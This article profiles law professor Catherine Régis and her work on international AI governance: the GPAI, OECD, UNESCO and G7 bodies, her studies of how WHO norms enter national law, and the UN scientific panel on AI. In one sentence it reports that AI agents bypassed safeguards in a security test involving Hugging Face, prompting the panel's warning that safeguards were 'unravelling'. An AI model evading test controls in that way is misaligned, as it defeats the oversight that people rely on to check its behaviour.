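# Catherine Régis on international and global AI governance

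## Catherine Régis's work and the international bodies it concerns

Catherine Régis is a professor of law at the Université de Montréal. She studies how international organisations influence what states do, first in health and now mainly in artificial intelligence. Her field is global AI governance, which covers the rules, bodies and processes that states and others use to try to steer AI across borders. She has also held posts in or alongside the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), UNESCO and the G7. Nearly everything these bodies have produced on AI is advice that governments may decline to follow, so whether such advice has any effect matters to her research and to any judgement of her work in those posts.

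### From health law to AI governance

Régis came to AI from health law. She holds law degrees from Montréal, Sherbrooke and Toronto and a certificate in clinical ethics from Geneva, according to *Catherine Régis*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that awarded her one of her chairs. From 2013 to 2024 she also held a Canada Research Chair, which the Council of Canadian Academies' *Catherine Régis* (2022) describes as a chair in health law and policy. With colleagues in law and health policy, she studied the World Health Organization's (WHO) normative leadership, meaning its capacity to produce norms that states take up.

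Her work on AI began with principles and human rights. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute where she is an associate member, she sat on the scientific committee of the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for the responsible development of AI. She has held a chair in AI and human rights since 2023, according to CIFAR. She also continued to work on health. In a 2025 article on AI in health care, she and Joé Martineau sorted the legal and ethical problems into six groups: privacy, patients' autonomy, bias, liability, oversight, and the effect on jobs. The article recommends training health professionals, supporting them while they use AI, and building legal and ethical thinking into the tools.

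Her newest chair concerns science diplomacy, one of eight such chairs funded by the Quebec government's research fund. In science diplomacy, scientists use their knowledge to support relations between states, and diplomats help scientific projects across borders, according to Université Laval's *Diplomatie scientifique* (2024), which announces a related chair. Quebec's chief scientist, Quirion, whose office backs the plan for Régis's chair, describes it in *Quebec launches network of research chairs in science diplomacy*. The chair will examine how science diplomacy could serve AI governance and how AI could help people who practise science diplomacy. Quirion also promises a regularly updated map of global AI governance initiatives, policy briefs and training. The partner institutions include Oxford, Bologna and the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, as well as universities in Cameroon,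 Senegal and Benin.

Mila's profile *Catherine Régis* lists three main objectives for her work. She wants human rights considered at every stage of an AI system's life, and she wants to inform the rules for AI in systems such as health care and justice. Her other objective, which bears most directly on relations between states, is to help policymakers find "normative strategies" that contribute to an equitable distribution of AI's benefits across nations. Régis thus proposes to spread the benefits through norms, rather than by, for example, paying for data centres in poor countries or giving models away. The value of this approach depends on how the norms affect states and companies.

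### What the bodies can require of states

Multilateralism means that many states cooperate through common rules and institutions instead of each bargaining separately with the others. It produces both binding and non-binding norms. A state has a legal duty to obey a binding norm, usually because it ratified a treaty or joined an organisation with the power under its founding charter to make such rules. A non-binding norm is a recommendation, principle or guideline that states are expected to follow but are not legally obliged to. A government that ignores one may face criticism from other governments or its own citizens.

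The use of AI in courts shows the difference, since both kinds of norm exist for it. UNESCO (2024), in draft guidelines for courts and tribunals, advised judicial authorities to assess an AI system's effects on human rights before they deploy it. Judges in any country can use the guidelines, but none has to follow them. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding within the EU's market. It classes as high-risk any system that helps a judge research facts or apply the law to them, and this classification brings legal duties on risk management and human oversight once those provisions apply.

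The five international bodies that matter most for Régis's work differ in what they are able to adopt.

| Body | What it can do about AI | What binds states |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Compares national policies and drafts common principles; its members, mostly high-income states, adopted AI principles in 2019 | The AI principles are a recommendation. The OECD can also take binding decisions, but has taken none on AI |
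| GPAI | Brings governments and experts together for applied projects; it has worked in partnership with the OECD since 2024 | Nothing |
| UNESCO | Drafts ethical standards and trains officials and judges; its members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 | The recommendation does not bind. UNESCO conventions bind the states that ratify them, but none is devoted to AI |
| WHO | Issues guidance on AI in health care | The guidance does not bind. The International Health Regulations do, but they deal with the spread of disease |
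| UN General Assembly | Passes resolutions on AI and creates UN bodies, among them the 40-member UN Scientific Panel | Its AI resolutions are recommendations to states, though they can settle the UN's internal affairs |

Unlike the other bodies, GPAI was never meant to write norms. GPAI (2022) defined its task as running applied projects and sharing analysis and foresight. In a declaration that ActuIA reproduced, GPAI's members said the OECD's working group on AI governance complemented this project-based approach.

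The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. But states have been much more willing to sign texts that don't constrain them. At the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026, 86 countries including the United States and China endorsed a voluntary declaration. According to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, the United States had rejected the statement of the earlier Paris summit because it opened the door to outside constraints, and accepted the New Delhi text because it did not. If so, the declaration gained broad support because it required little, which is the standard criticism of non-binding norms. Defenders of such norms usually reply that officials and campaigners can cite a text with 86 signatures, and that a treaty without the leading AI powers would leave most of the industry unaffected.

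National laws add to the pile. Fragmentation is the spread of AI rules over many bodies and countries, with overlaps, gaps and inconsistent definitions. For Latin America and the Caribbean alone, the policy scholar Juan David Gutiérrez and his colleagues documented more than 600 regulatory instruments, some in force and many only proposed, in 25 countries and territories. He presented the figure at a Montréal workshop that Régis co-organised in September 2025, and IVADO's *Shaping the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Regulation* (2025) summarises the talks. (IVADO is the university consortium for AI research where she directs social innovation and international policy.)

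Suppose a company runs the same customer-service chatbot in Paris and Toronto. The EU's AI Act requires it to ensure that customers know they are talking to a machine. Canada had proposed a law on high-impact AI systems, but the bill stalled when Parliament was prorogued in 2025, and the nearest federal equivalent at that point was a voluntary code of conduct from 2023. The company can easily handle this difference alone by putting the European notice on both versions.

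It works less well when two authorities use the same word for different things. At the Montréal workshop, Isabella Wilkinson, a researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, separated technical transparency, which concerns how a model works, from public transparency, which is meant to let people without expertise follow and influence how AI is used. She found public transparency poorly defined even in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If one regulator wants engineering documents and another wants a plain account for the public, satisfying the first does nothing to satisfy the second. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* points out that complicated rules may protect already dominant firms, because large firms can hire lawyers for each market and small ones often cannot.

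Interoperability is how well different countries' rules can work together without being identical. In the chatbot case, Canada and the EU could agree to accept the same documentation while keeping different penalties. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, is one attempt at this. Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* counts 49 governments beyond the G7 that support it. Others no longer expect much from such efforts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* describes 2025 as the year when the debate moved from the ideal of coherence across borders to the reality of divided regulation.

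### Her international posts

Régis's most substantial post was in GPAI. In January 2022, Mila's *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022) announced that she would co-chair its working group on responsible AI until 2024, alongside the French roboticist Raja Chatila. A CIFAR biography also dates her term from 2022 to 2024, but IVADO's workshop summary gives 2021 to 2023. 2022 is the better starting year because Mila's announcement was made at the time. IVADO's *Catherine Régis appointed to the new position of Director of Social Innovation* (2023) still described her as co-chair in December 2023. On taking the post, she named respect for human rights and responsible innovation as a priority for the year and added that AI had to develop inclusively.

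GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) indicates what a co-chair could do. The group had 64 experts from 25 countries and met ten times that year before presenting its results to member governments in Tokyo. It ran four projects, on climate and biodiversity, social media, drug discovery, and pandemics. The social media project looked for ways governments could get answers to agreed questions about the effects of the systems that choose what users see. The projects followed priorities set by GPAI's council, and other experts led all four, so Régis's role was to steer the group and speak for it. The group also wanted more members from the Global South. Its 25 countries included India, Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, but no African state.

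Less is known about her time at the OECD. IVADO's 2023 announcement says she had served on the organisation's working group on trustworthy AI, but gives no dates or results of her work there. Her 2022 science diplomacy fellowship at the United Nations Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR) was a training programme and carried no authority over policy.

Since 2024 Régis has sat on the technical committee of UNESCO's programme on AI and the rule of law. UNESCO lists her among 20 experts who contributed to workshops and drafts for its guidelines on AI for courts and tribunals, but does not attribute any passage to her. Gutiérrez wrote the first version. In a UNESCO survey of people who work in the justice system, 44% already used AI tools for their work, but only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. The 2024 draft had thirteen principles. The final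 text has fifteen, and UNESCO offers it as a benchmark for national and regional standards, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*.

In 2025 she joined the G7's Gender Equality Advisory Council, an independent group that makes recommendations to the leaders of seven large industrial democracies. According to Women7 (2025), Canada, which held the G7 presidency, appointed nine members and its partners appointed eight. The Gender Equality Advisory Council (2025) asked the leaders to remove gender bias from AI training data, act against pornographic deepfakes, aim for women to hold at least 30% of senior AI and quantum technology posts by 2028, and create a US$1 billion fund for companies founded by women in those fields.

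Leaders could ignore every item, but they have sometimes acted on such advice. An earlier council's recommendation led the G7 to launch an annual dashboard of gender gaps in 2022, according to the Canadian presidency's account, reproduced in the G7 Research Group's *Gender Equality Advisory Council 2025* (2025). The latest edition of the dashboard has no data for the United States, according to the same account. The dashboard is fair evidence that advice can produce a monitoring tool, but weaker evidence that it changes what the monitored governments do.

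Régis also led the AI working group of U7+, an alliance of more than 50 universities, from 2020 to 2024, and sat on an advisory group on AI and elections in 2025, according to IVADO's profile *Catherine Régis*.

### Evidence for her views

The best evidence of what Régis thinks is what she has said or written on her own, and there is less of it than her long record suggests. Every title in CIFAR's lists of her relevant publications has a co-author or co-editor. Her talk on the UN Scientific Panel at the Montréal workshop is one of the fuller statements by her alone, but IVADO presents most of it in a summary by an editorial team that included students and a postdoctoral researcher from her own circle. The summary is probably faithful, though its exact phrases may be the team's.

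Régis's co-written texts show what she was willing to sign. They include the welcome she wrote with Chatila for the GPAI report, and *Gouverner avec l'IA*, a policy brief she wrote with Martin-Bariteau, Adams and others. The brief urges governments to rethink public services around concrete problems before they deploy AI. Neither text shows who proposed what, or what an author gave up to reach agreement. An edited book is weaker evidence of its editor's views, because an editor may include a chapter for the sake of debate and disagree with all of it.

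Papers from institutions she belongs to need the most caution. For example, the workshop programme cites a 2025 policy paper on the development of the UN Scientific Panel as Mila's, while IVADO's profile counts it among the results of her independent research. It is reasonable to treat the paper as work she contributed to, but not to read each of its recommendations as her personal position. GPAI, by contrast, stated in a notice that its working group's report gave the opinions of the experts involved and did not necessarily represent the views of member governments.

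The biographies have a different weakness, because they come from IVADO, Mila and CIFAR, which employ her, host her or fund her chairs and so have reason to present her career well. They are good sources for which posts she held, and mostly for when. They are little help in judging her influence in those posts, since sitting on a committee doesn't prove that the committee took her advice.

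## How international bodies influence states without binding rules

Régis's research on whether governments take international advice has dealt mainly with the WHO. From 2019 to 2024 she led a team at the Université de Montréal that searched the law of eight countries for references to the organisation. The team also interviewed 46 people, including WHO staff, academics and members of civil society groups. The project did not cover AI, but it is relevant to AI because the WHO, like the OECD and UNESCO, relies mostly on recommendations.

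The team studied normative leadership, a term that people at the WHO also use. In *Establishing the impact of WHO’s normative and standard-setting functions*, Askie, Thomas and colleagues (2023), writing as WHO staff, use it to cover both drafting sound guidelines and ensuring that states implement them. The WHO can draft guidelines by itself, but implementation depends on ministries, courts and professions that it does not control.

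### From a WHO document to national law

In *The empirical apprehension of the normative leadership of an international organization*, Régis, Foucault and colleagues (2024) divide the life of an international norm into creation, dissemination, compliance, implementation and feedback. They built this scheme from 128 works on subjects such as international health law and standardisation, nearly all selected from an initial 5,751.

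The process starts when the WHO issues a document, usually a guideline, classification, technical standard or declaration, but sometimes a treaty. Someone in a given country then has to notice it, which is hard because the WHO issues so many. By mid-2020, it had issued more than 400 documents on managing the COVID-19 pandemic.

People who pay attention to the World Health Organization may work far from the health ministry. *Who Listens to the World Health Organization (WHO)?*, from the O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University that took part in the project, breaks down the American federal regulations that cite the WHO by department. The health department accounted for 29%, the Department of Labor for 18.5% and the Department of Agriculture for 15%.

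Adoption can take many forms. A ministry may copy a WHO standard into the appendix of a regulation, or a doctor may rely on one in a medical report that later reaches a judge. The declaration of the COVID-19 pandemic was not binding and did not oblige any government to close a border, but it still had legal effects. Domestic law sometimes allowed such measures only if there was urgency and a danger to health, and authorities cited the declaration to show both.

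Régis and her colleagues consider a state compliant with a norm if it takes steps to implement the norm, the result matches it, and the norm is the reason for the match. They consider this last condition very difficult, and often impossible, to prove from the available data. So they looked for things they could observe: mentions of the WHO in national law in the main project, and matches between national measures and WHO advice in a separate study of the pandemic.

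### References to the WHO in eight countries

The University of Montreal's *The Normative Leadership of the World Health Organization* (2025) presents the main project's quantitative results for Brazil, Canada, Costa Rica, France, Israel, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. The researchers searched legal databases for laws, regulations and court decisions since 1990 that named the organisation. They did not select particular norms beforehand, because doing so might have favoured famous treaties over obscure guidelines.

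In the seven countries other than Brazil, the search returned 41,715 results. The team applied exclusion criteria and removed duplicates, which left 12,839. It then capped each country at about 1,000, using samples that kept the mix of years, types of instrument and levels of government, which left 4,915 instruments to read. In *A look back at the June 2, 2025 webinar*, Foucault and Régis give a final total of more than 5,800 for all eight countries.

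The most referenced WHO text was the International Classification of Diseases, a standard list of illnesses and their codes, with 1,959 references. The team took this as a sign that scientific and technical expertise helps WHO norms enter domestic law. Pierre Larouche, a co-author of the report, argued at the webinar that experts carry these norms through "parallel channels" outside the usual legislative process, especially when they give evidence in court. On this account, a norm can influence a court's judgment even if no government has decided to follow it.

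Crises also explain part of this influence. References to the WHO rose in all eight countries in 2020, but over the full period since 1990, mental health was the most frequent health topic in the seven-country data, and COVID-19 came third.

The countries differed a great deal. Regulations made up 28% of the references in Costa Rica and 30% in France, but only 7% in Canada and 5% in New Zealand. The researchers found more than 1,000 supreme court decisions citing the WHO in Costa Rica, Switzerland and Brazil, compared with four in the United States and one in New Zealand.

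Some of this probably reflects legal habit more than respect for the WHO. Hugo Muñoz, the project's Costa Rican expert, explained that his country's civil-law tradition requires an official act to bring a non-binding norm into domestic law, which could account for the many regulations. His explanation fits Costa Rica, and perhaps France, but not the whole sample. *Appréhender le leadership normatif de l’Organisation mondiale de la Santé*, the project summary by the Canada Research Chair in Health Law and Policy, reports no clear overall difference between civil-law and common-law countries. Presidential systems and the division of health powers within federations did seem to matter. For instance, it is useful for the WHO to persuade a president who can issue regulations.

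A reference to the WHO is fairly weak evidence of influence, since a party to a lawsuit can cite the organization and lose. Counting references can also miss influence, because legislators may draw on WHO advice without naming the WHO in the final text. For this reason, two speakers at the webinar, Sandra Hotz and Roojin Habibi, wanted further research on the legislative process. The counts are better evidence for the narrower claim that national authorities and litigants use far more than the WHO's binding rules. They cite recommendations, reports on a country's health system and even websites.

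The team therefore advises the WHO to keep in closer contact with finance and environment ministries, inform lawyers and judges about its norms, and build direct links with civil society and universities.

### Agreement without influence

In *National compliance with World Health Organization norms during the pandemic*, Régis, Larouche and colleagues (2021) compared the positions of Brazil, Canada, China, France and the United States on border controls and masks with those of the WHO from 31 December 2019 to 31 August 2020. They measured convergence, meaning that a state's position matches the WHO's, whatever the reason.

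States scored points for measures that matched WHO recommendations. On 4 February 2020, for example, the WHO opposed border closures but accepted travel restrictions if a state introduced them at the start of the crisis and based them on a risk analysis. A state that left its borders open scored one point out of one. A state that restricted travel scored half a point for each condition it met, so meeting only one counted as 50% convergence.

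The method produced a surprising result for Brazil, where the law converged significantly with the WHO's recommendations throughout the period even though President Jair Bolsonaro was publicly hostile to the organization. His speeches were therefore a poor guide to the WHO's influence in Brazil.

Convergence can also occur because the organisation changes its advice. In June 2020 the WHO began to recommend widespread mask-wearing under certain conditions, after many countries had adopted it. Those countries then matched WHO advice without having changed their policies. Régis and colleagues call this passive convergence, which makes it much harder to credit an international body with a change in national policy, especially when the body's members write its norms themselves.

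The scores are still useful because they show which parts of a recommendation states ignore. On masks, states most often failed to explain why mass use was feasible, or to consider how well non-medical masks filtered and let people breathe. The team suggests that the WHO should clarify a condition if states misunderstand it, help them if they lack the means, and make a better case for it if they are unwilling.

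### Why the WHO knows little about its own effects

A WHO norm can enter national law without helping patients. *Challenges for impact evaluation of WHO's normative output* (Régis, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) examines three sources of data that could show when this happens and finds all of them weak.

The WHO's constitution requires states to report each year on how they have followed its recommendations, but there is no common reporting standard and states do not comply systematically. The WHO also runs its own evaluations, which go deeper, but it had carried out only nine evaluations of its work in single countries since 2017, and member states approve which evaluations come next. Outside researchers don't need that approval, but they do need internal data and contacts in health ministries, which can be hard to get without the WHO's help.

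The WHO's evaluation of its norms at country level drew on consultations with more than 275 people but covered only six products, such as the list of essential medicines, in seven countries: Ethiopia, Jordan, Maldives, Pakistan, the Philippines, Rwanda and Uganda. None of these countries is in the Montréal team's sample, which consists mostly of rich countries and has no African state. The team had to leave out some countries because their legal databases were unreliable or hard to access. The team's findings may therefore hold less well where governments have fewer lawyers and less money to act on advice.

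Régis and colleagues want member states to accept impact evaluation for every WHO norm, with standard data collection methods and an open database of the results. They also propose a joint evaluation strategy, starting with a conference of states and partners, followed by a call for research proposals. The proposal is sensible but demanding for an organisation whose largest contributor, the United States, has since announced its departure.

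The same group has also studied ideas instead of legal texts. In *The World Health Organization as an engine of ideational robustness*, Denis, Foucault and colleagues (2024), with Régis as fourth of six authors, trace the history of the WHO's belief that it should promote health for everyone across borders. By ideational robustness they mean the WHO's ability to adapt this belief to new circumstances and so keep its legitimacy. From policy documents and other secondary sources, they conclude that robustness depends largely on the vision of the WHO's leaders, the structure they inherit and the political economy of international health. They call robustness a "powerful yet insufficient ingredient of policy success". Restating a good idea well can keep an organisation relevant, but it doesn't make governments fund what the organisation recommends.

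### From health to AI

Régis has written little about the WHO's guidance on AI. The WHO convened an expert group on AI in health in September 2019 and has since published several guidance documents, including one on large multimodal models, which can process images and other data as well as text. According to Mila, she has presented her work at the WHO and advises international organisations, including the WHO, on policy and responsible AI projects, but neither activity is a published assessment of whether the guidance works.

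The text closest to this topic is *High-reward, high-risk technologies?*, an article on AI in health care in which Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025) use WHO guidance as a standard. They take from it, for example, the idea that developers and users should continuously assess whether an AI system responds appropriately in the setting where they use it. They do not examine whether any hospital or government has followed this advice. They treat ethics charters and declarations, like laws, as sources of normativity, meaning that all of them guide behaviour. They also warn of "ethics washing", in which companies publish ethical commitments that users cannot check.

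Lessons for AI from the WHO studies are therefore inferences, and some apply better than others. The use of the disease classification suggests that states adopt definitions and technical standards more readily than broad principles. The OECD's definition of an AI system fits this pattern. Corfmat and colleagues note that it has gained international influence and that policy initiatives often refer to it. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both use similar definitions.

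The OECD cannot be credited with all of that. It revised its definition in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its law. More than half of the OECD's members belong to the EU, so those governments were shaping both texts. Something similar happened with masks, and counting the laws that contain the OECD's wording would not show who influenced whom.

The WHO also has advantages that the AI bodies lack. It has 194 member states and can adopt treaties and regulations, and its International Health Regulations bind 196 states. The OECD has only 38 members, and neither it nor GPAI has imposed binding AI rules on any state. The disease classification itself rests on a mix of binding and non-binding norms, so it is not a pure case of non-binding influence. The O'Neill Institute notes that it is sometimes considered "quasi-binding". If WHO recommendations gain authority from the organization's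 treaty powers, OECD recommendations will probably carry less authority.

On the other hand, formal powers have not guaranteed the WHO much influence. In *The normative authority of the World Health Organization*, Gostin, Sridhar and Hougendobler (2015) credit it with unprecedented constitutional powers but judge that it fell short of what its founders' generation expected, most recently in its response to Ebola. A later article, *The World Health Organization was born as a normative agency*, points out that states neglected its temporary recommendations during COVID-19, and argues for binding norms on threats such as antimicrobial resistance. Régis's finding that states use non-binding norms is compatible with that argument, since states may still drop these norms when they become burdensome.

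The comparison with AI is probably weakest here. A shared list of diseases saves everyone trouble and is easy for governments to adopt. But a company that delays a profitable AI model would lose money, and it may have no seat in the organisation that recommended the delay. WHO-style influence seems plausible for AI vocabulary, documentation and testing methods, but much less so for limits on what companies may build.

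### Coordination or a central body

The OECD AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are the main attempt to give national policies a common starting point. They state that AI should respect human rights and be transparent, robust and accountable, and they recommend policies such as investment in research and training. The G20 endorsed principles drawn from them within weeks of their adoption, which extended their reach to China and India. Each government is still free to decide what "transparent" requires.

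Canada and France promoted GPAI to handle the practical side, and it had 29 member states when Régis became co-chair of its responsible AI group. In July 2024 its members agreed to combine it with the OECD's work on AI under the GPAI name. Countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil, take part on equal terms. The merger removed duplication and brought GPAI's experts closer to the officials who write OECD policy, but it could also leave the experts less free to choose their subjects. Régis does not appear to have published an assessment of the new arrangement.

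In September 2024 the OECD and the UN announced that they would work together more closely on AI, including on scientific assessments of its risks and opportunities. This could give UN members outside the OECD access to OECD data and analysis, though it gives them no vote in the OECD. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel on AI.

More recent work has moved from principles to reporting. In 2025 the OECD began publishing reports in which AI developers describe how they apply the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process. A common format helps interoperability. But the companies describe their own conduct and can report that they have a policy without showing that it achieved anything, so the reports are open to the objection that Régis and her colleagues raised against self-assessment at the WHO.

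Some specialists think such partial arrangements are the best available. Overlapping bodies let willing states move ahead when others refuse, and work that stalls in one forum can continue in another. Supporters of a central body reply that overlap favours those with enough staff to follow every forum. A small foreign ministry may have one official to cover them all, and a company can pick the code that suits it.

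The WHO's experience suggests that a central AI body might gain trust as a source of standards and still fail to coordinate the other bodies. The WHO's constitution makes it the "directing and co-ordinating authority" on international health work, a stronger mandate than any AI body has. Yet *‘It’s far too complicated’*, an interview study of why fragmentation persists in global health, finds that no single institution can harmonise the many organisations in the field. Some interviewees thought the WHO was still held in high esteem for its norms, and one said that its stamp on a document gives people confidence.

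Régis's texts give only a loose indication of her position in this dispute. At the 2025 webinar she stressed that all the main groups her team interviewed saw the WHO as irreplaceable, and suggested that it could build on its comparative strengths and concentrate on areas where it is indispensable. Applied to AI, that suggestion would favour dividing the work among several bodies over having one do everything. But she was speaking about a health organisation short of money, and she does not address in her WHO studies whether AI needs a central authority.

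## The UN scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the newest international body in Régis's field. Its 40 experts review existing research and report on it to governments, but the panel cannot make rules, even non-binding ones. Régis discussed it in a talk a month after its creation, before it had any members. The panel has since published its first report and drawn its first serious criticism, so much of what she said can now be compared with what has happened.

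### What the panel does

The idea for the panel came from an advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023. Two of that body's recommendations, the panel and a yearly conference on AI governance, went into the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiation over the details, which the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls arduous.

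The outcome was resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

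The panel must issue one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it may add short briefs on particular themes. It does no research of its own. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Presumably, the panel could report how often a safety test misses dangerous behaviour in AI models, but it could not tell governments to ban models that fail the test.

The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Like the panel, the Dialogue cannot regulate. Its co-chairs summarise each discussion, but only the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, planned for New York in May 2027, have to seek "common understandings" among states. These understandings will feed into a review of the Compact, during which the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the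 Dialogue continue.

### Régis's talk in Montréal

IVADO's summary is the fullest record of Régis's talk at the Montréal workshop, but it misprints the resolution's number as 79/235.

Régis's main concern was how to connect science with policymaking when governments are reluctant to regulate. Science may then be a way to influence policy, an approach she linked to smart power, which combines persuasion with pressure. A panel of scientists can't threaten anyone, so the pressure has to come from people who use its findings. Guterres tried to apply it when the first report came out in July 2026. According to Mila, he told reporters that the scientific data was now available and that leaders could no longer claim otherwise.

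Régis looked for lessons in two earlier efforts, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the International AI Safety Report. Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila described the Safety Report at the same workshop. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 70 experts contributed. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments might reduce them. Régis thought both efforts, despite certain weaknesses, showed that scientists can influence global governance. The summary does not mention any particular government decision that either one changed.

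Régis saw a possible trade-off between scientific rigour and responsiveness to policy. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the IPCC takes six to seven years over an assessment, which leaves time for extensive review. The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its report on 1 July. Four months is very little time for 40 people who meet mainly online. The panel called the report preliminary and promised a comprehensive one for 2027.

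The panel has also reacted to events between reports. In September it warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents breached them during a security test involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). An assessment on the IPCC's timetable would have come out long after companies replaced the models involved. But Oweke points out that the panel's quicker thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

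Her other trade-off was between timeliness and inclusivity. The UN took almost six months to fill the panel, partly because it invited applications from around the world. Members are unpaid, and *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American think tank AEI, warns that experts in the Global South may already be short of resources in their jobs. Under tight deadlines, the members whose employers can best spare them may contribute the most.

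Régis then turned to academic research, including work on how norms are used to exert influence, the subject of her WHO studies. She also raised "hollow multilateralism", in which autocratic governments keep the outward forms of cooperation but remove its substance. For example, a government could praise the panel and send a minister to every Dialogue while working to prevent any agreement there. The summary names no government that does this. Autocracies aren't the only obstacle, since the United States openly rejected the statement of the 2025 Paris AI summit.

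Finally, she discussed epistemic communities, networks of recognised experts whose shared knowledge shapes policy, especially under uncertainty. The idea fits AI because governments cannot wait for certainty. When it announced the preliminary report, the United Nations (2026) warned that clear evidence may come too late for them to use. Prud'homme had described the same dilemma in Montréal. But an epistemic community is most persuasive when its members agree, which gives the panel a reason to play down its disagreements.

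Régis concluded that the panel was very promising and that strained multilateral institutions needed a demonstrable success. She thought four questions were unsettled: what counts as expertise, how to handle conflicts of interest, how to consult industry and civil society, and how the panel should relate to politics.

### Proposals from Mila and Oxford

Several groups had already sent the UN their own designs for the panel. In the abstract of her talk, Régis cited one of them, Mila's March 2025 policy paper *The Development of the UN Scientific Panel on AI*, which followed a roundtable that Mila hosted that January. The aims were to secure the panel's scientific independence, legitimacy and policy relevance, according to Mila's *AI Governance, Policy and Inclusion*, which names no authors. The policy paper's recommendations are not necessarily Régis's own.

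*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written at Oxford, had very similar aims and proposed a detailed structure. A council of 40 member states would approve the experts and the final report. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft the report with the help of four working groups. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but the council could change the text only by a two-thirds majority, whereas the IPCC relies on consensus. Morse, Trager and Lall expected that a report with states' formal support would have more effect on policy.

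The UN created no such council, and the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Oxford design would also have kept current employees of companies and governments off the expert committee and allowed no more than three people with industry ties in each working group. Under the resolution, candidates are only asked to disclose such ties. The panel is therefore further from governments than the Oxford design, but closer to industry.

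### The members and their interests

The UN held an open call for the panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. He called the panel a "foundational step" towards a global scientific understanding of AI (Desmarais, 2026, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*). The UN lists its selection criteria as expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by region and gender, but has not explained how it weighed them against each other.

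Most of the experts listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members* work in computer science or AI. The others include a philosopher, a specialist in children's digital rights and a physicist who studies space radiation. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who founded Mila, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. None of the short biographies mentions legal training, which is surprising for a panel that reports on human rights and governance.

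Conflicts of interest have caused more trouble. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. It also does not specify when a member should withdraw from a discussion. The panel includes employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, and a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank.

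A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of the panel's independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) observe that the report names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but gives no amounts or conditions for the funding and no declarations of members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended the panel, so she is hardly an opponent of it.

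The UN holds that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel impartial. Some other bodies do more. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database, and the IPCC keeps disclosures confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules on recusal.

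In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties strengthen the case for publishing declarations, though they don't show that a donor influenced any finding.

Bengio's other roles have raised similar questions. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, notes that in 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila without competition, citing Bengio's role as chair of the Safety Report. Kahl accepts that each of Bengio's roles may be properly governed, but asks who checks how they combine. Régis has some connection to Bengio's work. She is an associate member of Mila, and her talk cited the Safety Report. But she gave the talk almost six months before the panel elected him, so she was not defending his leadership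 of it.

### Industry and civil society

The resolution lets the panel consult outside experts informally, but creates no formal channel for companies or civil society groups. Morse and colleagues had proposed a standing council for each, meeting at least three times a year. They argued that companies know more than anyone else about AI's capabilities and risks, and would share more of what they know if the meetings were regular.

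Large companies have other ways to reach the UN. In July 2026 Common Dreams reported that the UN and its telecommunications agency were convening an AI for Good Global Commission. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, was to co-chair it with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, and the chief executive of Amazon was among the members. Salesforce's chief scientist was also on the scientific panel.

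The panel would still depend on industry if it removed company employees. In its preliminary report, the panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Yet according to Tucker and colleagues, the report's claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, such as benchmark scores. Outsiders often have no better evidence, but the panel could at least explain how it corrects for this reliance.

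### Disputes over the first report

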